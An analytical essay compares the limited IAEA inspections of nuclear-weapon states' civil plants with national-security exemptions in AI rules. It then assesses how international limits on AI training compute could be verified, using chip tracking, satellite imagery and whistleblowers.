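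This is a good defence against the charge of bad faith, but Shea's objection stands. An inspection that a state can lawfully end by sending a letter cannot assure anyone that the state is disarming. India's agreement shows that a country with nuclear weapons can accept a much stricter rule if it needs foreign uranium and reactors badly enough. The five already had access to the nuclear market when they negotiated their agreements, so other countries had less to offer them in return for giving up the right to withdraw.

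Suppliers have avoided the problem by putting the restriction in the sales contract. The IAEA now considers such contracts when it chooses plants to inspect, because its first factor is whether selecting a plant would satisfy a legal obligation the state has under another agreement. Inspectors then provide independent evidence about whether the state is keeping its promise to the supplier. A careful supplier would also require the buyer to report any withdrawal to it directly, because the IAEA's published conclusion would be the same whether or not one occurred.

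For this purpose, inspecting a few plants can be very useful. Russia wanted to know what China was doing with Russian centrifuges, and inspectors at that one enrichment plant could tell it without reaching a conclusion about China's whole nuclear industry.

### Unequal treatment

Some non-nuclear-weapon states still complain that they must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities while the five nuclear-weapon states need not. Hiroshima for Global Peace reports that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, again demanded that the five accept full-scope safeguards at a 2023 preparatory meeting for the NPT Review Conference.

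The voluntary offers were originally justified as a way to equalise the commercial burden of inspection. That justification is much weaker now than in 1967. The IAEA inspects a Japanese power company's reactors throughout their lives, but in 2022 it had no American, British, French or Russian power reactor under safeguards, and only one in China. According to the NRC, the IAEA selected and inspected 13 licensed American plants between 1980 and 2005. More than 250 are now eligible.

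France can make the argument more convincingly than the others, because Euratom inspects its whole civil industry. Urenco's plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands also still face a roughly similar inspection burden. Urenco became one of the world's largest sellers of enrichment with most of its plants under compulsory inspection. This suggests that the industrial states of the 1960s overestimated the harm inspections would do to their companies, though their protests also helped make the inspections less intrusive.

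The Non-Aligned Movement objects more on principle than over lost sales. Fisher argued in 1966 that inspecting a nuclear power's peaceful activities is of little use while that power remains free to make material for weapons, and that reply still applies to this objection.

Full-scope safeguards would also work differently in a country with a lawful weapons programme. If inspectors in Japan found a store of plutonium that was missing from the accounts, Japan would have broken its agreement, because the accounts should include all its plutonium. If they found the same store in the United States, officials could say it belonged to the weapons programme, and the IAEA would have no list of military plutonium to check this against.

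The demand has some practical merit, because if every civil plant were under safeguards, a state would have to give notice or break its agreement before using civil material in weapons. At present, a state can often repurpose material in an unselected plant without any inspector being able to notice.

### Money spent where bombs already exist

Governments have worried about the cost since 1970. The IAEA says its finances have not kept pace with recent growth in the amount of material and the number of plants under safeguards. On the face of it, an inspector who spends a week at a British plutonium store is wasting time that the IAEA could use in a country that might be seeking its first bomb.

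The sums involved are probably small. In 2023 the IAEA spent about €190 million on verification worldwide, with €161.8 million from its regular budget and €28.4 million from extra contributions. Its public statement does not break this down by country, but the British figures allow a rough guess. The IAEA made 31 inspections at four British plants in 2025, or about eight per plant. At that rate, ten plants would need about 80 inspections a year. That is less than 3 per cent of the nearly 3,000 field verifications the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2025, and the same share of the 2023 spending would be about €5 million.

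The true figure could easily be double that or more. A visit to an enrichment or reprocessing plant takes much longer than one to a research reactor, and the IAEA counts some field verifications that are not inspections. But even €10 million would be about 5 per cent of the total.

Moving the money elsewhere would not fix the IAEA's worst problems either, because they come from a lack of access, which more staff would do little to change. In 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors, and the IAEA said this seriously affected its work at the country's enrichment plants. North Korea has not allowed any verification since April 2009.

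The IAEA also benefits from the inspections it pays for. The other two factors it considers when choosing plants are the chance to try out new methods and the work saved by checking exports before they leave. Suppose a French enrichment plant sends 60 cylinders of uranium to six countries where inspection is compulsory. Inspectors can measure and seal all 60 at the plant. Their colleagues in the six countries can then check the seals and tags instead of repeating most of the measurements.

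Whether the IAEA needs nuclear-weapon states for training and trials depends on the plant. It can practise at enrichment and reprocessing plants in Japan, which it must inspect anyway. But it needs a nuclear-weapon state for designs that exist nowhere else, and the gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay is the best recent example.

The IAEA also uses the Additional Protocols in the five states to gather information that could improve its conclusions about countries under compulsory inspection. If an American company reports exporting specialised nuclear equipment, for example, the IAEA can check whether the buyer's government reported it too. The American protocol allows short-notice visits much like those in non-nuclear-weapon states, and the United States was the first of the five to host one. The French and British protocols provide for such visits on narrower terms.

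The IAEA introduces its three factors with the words "such factors as", so it may consider others. But it mentions neither the size of the state's weapons programme nor fair competition between companies, which was the reason for the 1967 offer. Its reasons for inspecting these plants now mostly concern its work in other countries.

### Calls for wider inspection

NPT members review the treaty roughly every five years at a conference that normally adopts its final document by consensus, so a single government can block the document. The members have asked several times for more inspections in the nuclear-weapon states. The 1985 conference recommended looking into safeguards for more of those states' civil plants, as the IAEA's resources allowed. It also recommended considering whether these states should separate their civil plants from their military ones, as India did two decades later.

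The 2010 conference agreed on a plan of 64 actions. In Action 30, the members called for wider use of safeguards at peaceful plants in the nuclear-weapon states under the existing voluntary agreements, in the most economical and practical way and taking account of the IAEA's resources. They also agreed that comprehensive agreements and Additional Protocols should apply everywhere once all nuclear weapons had been eliminated.

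Action 30 set no deadline or number of plants, and it let each state choose which plants to list. The condition about resources also gave the IAEA a good reason to select few plants. The text probably had to be this vague because the five nuclear-weapon states also had to agree to it.

Longer lists alone cannot satisfy the call, because the IAEA inspects so few of the plants that China and the United States already list. If governments want the IAEA to inspect many more plants in these countries, they will have to pay for it. The governments that most want equal treatment would presumably prefer the nuclear-weapon states to pay, as the United States did when inspections resumed there in 1994.

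Action 30 does not distinguish between kinds of plant, but the members might gain much more from inspections at a few well-chosen plants than from a large increase in the total. Inspecting 50 more ordinary power reactors would show that the five were sharing the burden, while other governments would learn about material that could quickly become part of a weapon if the IAEA inspected China's new reprocessing plants or one of Russia's large enrichment plants.

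Since 2010 the conferences have produced no successor to the plan. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document, which referred to the Russian-occupied nuclear power station at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. The 2026 conference also failed. The following month, *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (Hossain, 2026) described non-proliferation as a cause that unites the international community in principle, except for a few states.

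The safeguards agreements do not depend on these conferences, so inspectors can keep working at the selected plants. But the members have now failed three times in a row to agree on anything that might strengthen Action 30, which remains their most recent agreed position on inspecting the nuclear-weapon states.

### A ban on producing weapons material

Lord Carrington's 1967 complaint that the agreements leave out weapons production still applies, and India's critics add that the deal behind its inspections can free uranium for military use. Supporters can still argue that the voluntary agreements help prepare for a treaty that would cover military production.

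The proposed treaty would have countries stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons and let inspectors check that they have. The UN General Assembly called for it in 1993. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva, agreed on a mandate for talks. The Conference works by consensus and has never got far with the negotiations. In 2009 it adopted a work programme that included them, but Pakistan then prevented them from starting.

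Pakistan objects that a ban on new production alone would freeze its disadvantage against India, which has a larger stock of material that it could use in weapons. Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks as well. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer produce material for weapons. China has made no such public commitment.

Inspectors would concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing plants. They would also have to track newly produced plutonium and highly enriched uranium to make sure none of it went into warheads, watch closed military plants for signs that they had restarted, and have some way to look for secret plants.

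Some of the five states are much closer to such a system than others. Britain and France already have international inspectors at their enrichment plants. Russia would have to admit them to its four large enrichment plants, and China would have to admit them to its reprocessing plants and the enrichment plants it has built with its own centrifuges.

Where inspectors already work at such plants, the voluntary agreements would save years of preparation. The IAEA would already have design information and tested instruments, the operator would be used to keeping accounts in the required form, and the state would have some experience of protecting its secrets during visits. The legal terms would have to change much more. A state could no longer choose which enrichment plants to list or withdraw newly made material for weapons by giving notice. It would probably still want highly enriched uranium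 for submarines, so negotiators would need a way to check that the uranium stayed in naval fuel without revealing the reactor's design.

Under such a treaty, a clean report would become relevant to the size of an arsenal. Inspectors with access to all the declared enrichment and reprocessing plants, and a fair chance of finding an undeclared one, would be more likely to give a clean report to a state that had stopped making weapons material than to one that had not. The foreign government in the earlier example could then use the report to revise its suspicion that the state was making more.

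It still could not rule out more warheads, because the treaty might not cover existing stocks of fissile material. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. It already had enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium to do so, although it had announced more than 25 years earlier that it had stopped making either for explosives.

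## Where AI rules exempt governments

AI law already contains exclusions like the one in the American nuclear agreement for activities of "direct national security significance". Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate companies' general-purpose models, itself or through outside experts, and fine companies that refuse access. But the Act does not apply to military or national security work.

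### Civilian and military use under the EU's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whoever does the work for them. It also exempts AI systems sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not on who owns it. It covers a private company that builds a targeting system for an army, but not a government office that uses AI to decide welfare claims. Police forces are not exempt either, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose.

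artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a passage from the Act's introduction, gives the reasons. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of the member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. Neither reason implies that military AI is safer.

The recital also deals with systems that move between civilian and military use:

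| Original purpose | Later use | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Military or national security | Civilian or police work, even temporarily | Yes; the new user must ensure that the system complies |
| Both military and civilian | Each customer's own purpose | Yes, to the company selling it, but not to an army's military use |
| Civilian or police work | Military or national security, with or without changes | Not to that use |

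Suppose a company sells an image-analysis system to hospitals and to an army. The company must meet the Act's requirements because it has civilian customers. If the army then retrains its copy to pick out targets, the retrained version is outside the Act, and the recital does not require the army to tell anyone. A nuclear-weapon state that withdraws uranium from safeguards, by contrast, must notify the IAEA. The uranium also leaves the civilian plant, whereas the hospitals' copy of the AI system does not change, so someone examining it would see no sign of the military version.

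The boundary of the exemption is unclear in places. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, says it is hard to distinguish national security, which the EU AI Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. An interior ministry's system for detecting terrorist plots could plausibly fall under either. According to the legal journal eucrim, the Commission's 2025 guidelines call for the exclusions to be read narrowly. The EU's Court of Justice might also require a narrow reading. In 2020 it held that EU privacy law applies when a government orders telephone companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies, and Verfassungsblog raises the possibility that the court will bring the AI Act into line with existing case law. For now, the ministry that wants the exemption will usually be the first to decide whether it qualifies.

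Research has a separate exemption. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market. *Recital 97* excludes models used only for such research from the definition of a general-purpose model. Companies benefit too, but they must comply once they put the model on the market, which most have to do to earn money from it. A state laboratory might never release its model, so it might never have to comply.

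### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 requires each country to apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For other companies, a country may apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". In ordinary matters, therefore, the convention is stricter for governments than for other companies.

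A country need not apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The European Commission (2025) explains that this exclusion follows the Council of Europe's own statute.

The convention's explanatory report extends the national security exemption to every type of entity, according to *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. A company analysing intercepted messages for an intelligence agency would therefore be exempt along with the agency. The post calls this a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong because the duty to respect international law remains. But the convention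 creates no inspectorate, so a foreign government would have little way to check whether the agency was meeting that duty.

### What American companies promised in 2026

The main national arrangement in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

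In the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. Both report to a committee of the company's board, which must ensure that any problems are fixed.

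According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Presumably each company will choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working as intended. It could find that they all are without learning of a model that the company never put under those controls.

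None of the four commitments requires the company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government, and none lets the auditor stop a release. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

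Trump signed the accord, but only the companies made commitments in it. No federal agency promised to let an auditor examine its AI, even AI used for civilian work. In this respect the accord is narrower than Johnson's 1967 offer of nuclear inspections, which covered the government's own civilian plants.

The accord's promises cover a company's models without distinguishing between customers, so they do not expressly exclude work for the government. An auditor could therefore ask to see a version made for the army. But if the work is classified, the auditor would need a security clearance, which the company cannot grant.

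Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator who works alongside the staff can probably learn more about an unfinished model than an auditor who reads reports about it. But this too is a promise that the companies could withdraw, and embedded evaluators would need the same clearances for classified work.

Illinois has an audit law for AI companies, which it can enforce, unlike the voluntary promises. It cannot use that law to inspect the Pentagon, because the US Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations unless Congress allows it. States can generally regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies, but a state audit requirement would not entitle an auditor to see classified work.

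### Military AI in the US–China talks

Talks between the United States and China cover military AI but include no arrangement for inspection. In late September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the US statement says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

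A communication channel could help in an emergency. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents breaking into American or Chinese infrastructure by accident and says it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Whether a channel helps depends largely on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The other side would also have to believe the assurance, which is difficult when it can't examine the system involved.

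Before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each country could learn how the other tests its models without gaining any right to test the other's models itself.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as meaning that no major military operation should start without a human involved. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the broad version but might be acceptable under the narrow one.

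No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control but does not specifically mention the military. Two years earlier, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its written summary. The new understanding is broader, but the public has only Bessent's description of it.

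TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with access to the equipment, because the promise concerns how people use a system. An officer who approved every machine recommendation within seconds would still count as a human being involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

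Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### How far armed forces depend on commercial models

The American armed forces buy much of their most advanced AI from the companies that signed the accord. In June and July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to the department's notice, the OpenAI contract covered prototypes for both "warfighting and enterprise domains", which includes office work as well as combat. That December, the department launched GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini model to its roughly three million staff for unclassified work.

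Some government agencies use special versions of commercial AI models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. It had built them to refuse less often when working with classified information. An outside evaluator who tested how readily the commercial Claude refused requests could not assume that the government version would behave the same way. Findings about capabilities would probably apply to the government version better than findings about refusals, if both versions came from the same original training.

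A company may also put its model on a government computer. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. The weapons programme and a civilian product would then share a machine, as they did at Calder Hall, where the reactors produced both plutonium for weapons and electricity for the public.

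The data centres are easier to tell apart. Amazon keeps its cloud regions for secret and top secret work separate from its ordinary cloud. In November 2025 it promised to spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its classified and unclassified government regions. An inspector could visit Amazon's commercial data centres without entering the classified ones. But a company can train a model in a commercial data centre and then send a copy to a classified one, so separate buildings are little evidence that the models are separate.

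Contracts set some limits on what the armed forces may do with AI models. In February 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. OpenAI then announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. It said it would provide them only through the cloud, keep its own safety systems running and involve employees with security clearances. These employees may learn more about military use than any outside auditor, but they work for OpenAI.

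Suppliers lose even this access when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then run a copy on their own computers. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot from Meta's published model Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it. The French armed forces ministry, by contrast, announced a formal agreement with the French company Mistral in January 2026. Mistral must comply with the AI Act for its civilian products, but it also supplies users whom the Act exempts.

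Governments also train models themselves. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi developed the Falcon models, and Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025. Neither matched the best commercial models, and no government is publicly known to have trained a general-purpose model that did, though a secret project could exist.

The United States is acquiring enough computing power to try. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Each chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If a training run achieved 40 per cent of that, the whole machine would perform:

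100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Solstice could perform that many in about 31 hours. The Energy Department intends the machine for scientific research and has not announced plans to train a general-purpose model on it. If the department did train one, the White House accord would not require an outside audit, because the department is not a party to the companies' commitments.

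## Would inspecting only commercial AI be credible?

Two governments could agree to inspections of commercial AI in both countries and leave their own military and intelligence systems out. They might make any of three promises about the arrangement:

- Companies in the two countries will bear equal burdens from inspection and testing.
- Commercial developers will follow the safety practices they have announced.
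- Nobody in either country, including the government, will train an AI system beyond an agreed limit.

Exempting state AI weakens the promise of equal burdens only a little and the promise about safety practices somewhat more, but it makes the training limit impossible to verify.

### Testing the split against each promise

Suppose American and Chinese law both require six weeks of safety tests before a company releases a new model. An American company that loses six weeks of sales wants to know that its Chinese competitor loses them too. Inspectors can check this from test records and release dates. A secret military laboratory doesn't compete for the same customers, so the American company loses no sales if the laboratory is exempt. That would change if a government trained a model in an exempt laboratory, skipped the tests and gave the model to a company to sell. The agreement could prevent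 this by covering every model on the market, whoever trained it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives the example of a safety rule requiring developers to test how much their models help people make weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors need to establish that the tested model is the one customers use and that the results are genuine, and they can do both without seeing any state AI. But if a company promises to test all its large models, inspectors also have to establish that it has no untested ones. To do that, they must account for all the company's large-scale computing, which is difficult if some of it is classified.

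The training limit is the most ambitious promise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors campaign for a pause in AI development, calls for a worldwide cap on the computing operations used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds four with a strict limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If inspectors can't enter state laboratories, they can't tell whether a government has kept to any of these limits. A clean report on the companies would not settle a suspicion about the government, just as clean reports on civil nuclear plants would not settle one about a growing arsenal in the earlier example.

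### Reasons to start with companies

Companies own most of the world's advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, though some of these companies rent chips to governments. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies.

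Even if the commercial share of chips is large, a government would need only 100,000 chips, or half a per cent of the total, for a very large training run. That is a good reason not to rely on inspecting only commercial AI to enforce a training limit. It matters less for safety practices, because a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen has no access to classified systems and will probably use a commercial product.

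Supporters also expect inspections to develop methods and build trust. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the agency later extended them. He suggests a similar path for AI, in which an international agency would first compare companies' published policies with regulations and independent findings, then try out remote monitoring, and eventually audit data centres. Some of this work has started. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

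However, the compulsory nuclear safeguards became much wider, while the voluntary agreements still cover only about ten plants. Methods that inspectors develop in commercial data centres would probably work in state ones too, but a government would still have to let the inspectors in. If the parties want the agreement to cover more over time, they should probably set a date in the original text for reconsidering the exemption for state AI.

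The third argument is that governments may not accept wider inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. In one of these works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers yet share a comparable interest in restraining AI.

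In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) also suspect it is too early for AI arms control. They recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation but set no limits. Inspecting companies would be one such measure.

The danger is that a narrow agreement takes the place of a better one. A president could point to the inspectors and tell voters that AI was under control. The inspectorate could make this harder by stating in every annual report that it had examined no state AI.

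### Copying a model leaves no shortage

Inspectors can measure the shortage when uranium is taken from a store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. So inspectors could check the company's copy every day without learning that an intelligence agency had another.

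The usual answer is to count chips, which nobody can copy. Baker and colleagues base their whole scheme on accounting for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips working for months. Training a leading model takes that much computing, and so does serving one to millions of users.

This answer covers training from scratch much better than it covers what a government might do with a finished commercial model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists known ways around a training limit: improving an existing model with a small amount of further training, using a large model to teach a new one, enlarging a model after its initial training, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. An exempt laboratory with a copy of a leading commercial model could use any of these methods. Its own training run might stay far below the limit even if the resulting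 system was more dangerous than the model inspectors had tested.

### Shared chips and staff

Because armed forces rely on commercial AI, many of the same people and machines work for both sides. Classified work inside a listed data centre would cause particular trouble. Suppose a company has a million listed chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and tells inspectors that 5 per cent of its computing is classified. That is equivalent to 50,000 chips:

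50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that speed, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 289 days. Inspectors could account perfectly for the other 95 per cent and still not know whether the company had trained a large model for the government or an untested one for itself.

The best reply is that the overlap between commercial and state AI also helps inspectors. They can learn a lot about a military system by testing the commercial model it came from, and a government that depends on companies can't easily hide how many chips those companies have. The parties could also require classified work to be done in separate buildings with separate chips, much as India had to separate its reactors. Inspectors could then insist on a full account of the computing in any listed building. The separation would cost money, because neither side could use the other's idle chips,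 and it wouldn't stop people from copying models.

### If a government took over the most advanced work

Inspecting only commercial AI would lose most of its value if a government brought the leading developers into a single national project. Belfield proposes a version of this, in which the United States, its allies and companies would form a partnership to train the largest models at highly secure sites. In 2024 he expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, at a cost few companies could afford. His plan is to start with a pilot, increase the investment, absorb the remaining projects and only then pursue agreements with adversaries.

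In the years before those agreements, inspectors at the remaining commercial sites would be checking older or smaller models. Only the companies left outside the project would bear the burden of inspection. Inspectors could report no violations while the country's most capable system was in a building they could not enter.

A public–private project might develop both medicines and weapons, so whether it was exempt from inspection would depend on who decided what counts as state AI. If an AI agreement let each government decide alone, as India did with its reactors, any government could exempt its national project by calling it a security programme.

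Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than competing efforts by large companies or individual states. It would also be easier to negotiate about, since the parties would discuss a few sites instead of dozens. The inspections might also give some warning. If a company's listed chips fell from 400,000 to 250,000 in six months and its senior researchers left at the same time, inspectors would ask where both had gone. But if a government bought new chips for the project, the company's count would not change.

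### An unlisted cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose a country has a million listed chips and inspectors watch all of them continuously. The government also has an unlisted cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about what an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, achieves in training. The cluster's speed is:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

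A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations then takes:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

Inspectors see 91 per cent of the country's chips, and better inspection of those chips would not lengthen the 145 days by an hour.

The size of cluster a government would have to hide depends on the limit. This table shows how many of the same chips would reach each limit in 145 days, using Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s:

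| Training limit | Chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 200 | 0.2 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,000 | 2 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations | 200,000 | 200 MW |

A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one. It also becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms let developers build the same capability with fewer operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit regularly, but each reduction would make the smallest illegal cluster easier to hide.

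### Looking for undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking what a party has declared and checking that it has left nothing out. These correspond to correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards. They add that a cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker, so excellent inspections of declared data centres can't make up for a poor search for hidden ones.

Chip accounting is the most direct way to test completeness. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines and memory those chips require, so an agency could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Software could later confirm roughly where the chip was. A trusted server would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is less than 1,500 km away. Ansari reports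 an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

The starting list makes a great difference. If inspectors draw 50 chips at random from the factory records in the example, and 100,000 of the 1.1 million chips are in the unlisted cluster, the chance of drawing at least one of those is:

1 − (10/11)⁵⁰ = 99 per cent

If inspectors ask to see a chip that is in an undeclared cluster, the government can't show it without revealing the cluster. If they instead draw 50 chips from the government's list of declared chips, they have no chance of finding the cluster, because its chips aren't on that list. To find a cluster of only 2,000 chips with the same confidence, they would need to draw about 2,300 chips from the factory records.

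Factory records can't account for every chip companies sold before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million existing chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search, enough for ten clusters like the one in the example. Smuggling adds to the problem. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want authorities to monitor the black market, partly to make sure state projects aren't buying chips there. They also doubt that the security built into current chips would withstand an attack by a state.

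Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery that would look out of place on an ordinary building of its size. The equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, even though nobody was trying to hide any of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think building a hidden site of 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they do not rule it out.

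Electricity records could point to the same sites, but cryptocurrency mines and aluminium smelters also use a lot of power around the clock. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise a false alarm.

Other methods track spending and staff. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for large purchases of chips and data centre components, and checking that the hundreds or thousands of specialists who could run a secret project are working elsewhere. A large project is also more likely to have a whistleblower. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4. If each person in a project of that size independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94 per cent. With 30 carefully chosen people, it is 26 per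 cent. Such small teams may become possible if AI systems take over more of the research.

National intelligence agencies can search without the other government's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them.

Exempting state AI weakens all these methods, and better technology can't fix that, because an unlisted cluster may be legal. Inspectors who discovered one could only ask whose it was, and the government could answer that it was doing military work. An engineer there would have no violation to report and might go to prison for talking. A search is useful only if the agreement makes something about the cluster illegal, such as its size or the failure to declare it.

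### Checking declared data centres

Most of the other proposals concern sites inspectors already know about. Inspectors can visit them, read the billing records and use power and network data to tell training from other work. According to Ansari, software has made this distinction with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator was not trying to deceive it.

To catch a dishonest operator, inspectors could attach devices that sample the data passing between chips, or meter the electricity used and compare it with the work declared. They could also ask the company to save snapshots of a model during training, then rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they get the same result. The most ambitious idea is to build a tamper-resistant counter into each chip to record how many operations it performs.

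The table gives the maturity that each source claims:

| Method | Can it reveal an undeclared site? | Claimed maturity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Yes, mainly for new chips | Near-term engineering | Ansari |
| Satellite images | Yes, if the site is large | Works above about 10 MW without concealment | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Electricity monitoring | Sometimes | Usable now for rough detection | Ansari |
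| Financial intelligence | Sometimes | Feasible within a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, if staff talk | Simple to start, effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| National intelligence | Yes | Established practice, effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| Visits to data centres | No | Usable now | Ansari |
| Data taps and power meters at the chips | No | Unsolved technical problems | Baker and colleagues |
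| Repeating parts of a training run | No | Needs research | Ansari |
| Counters inside chips | No | Up to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread | Ansari |

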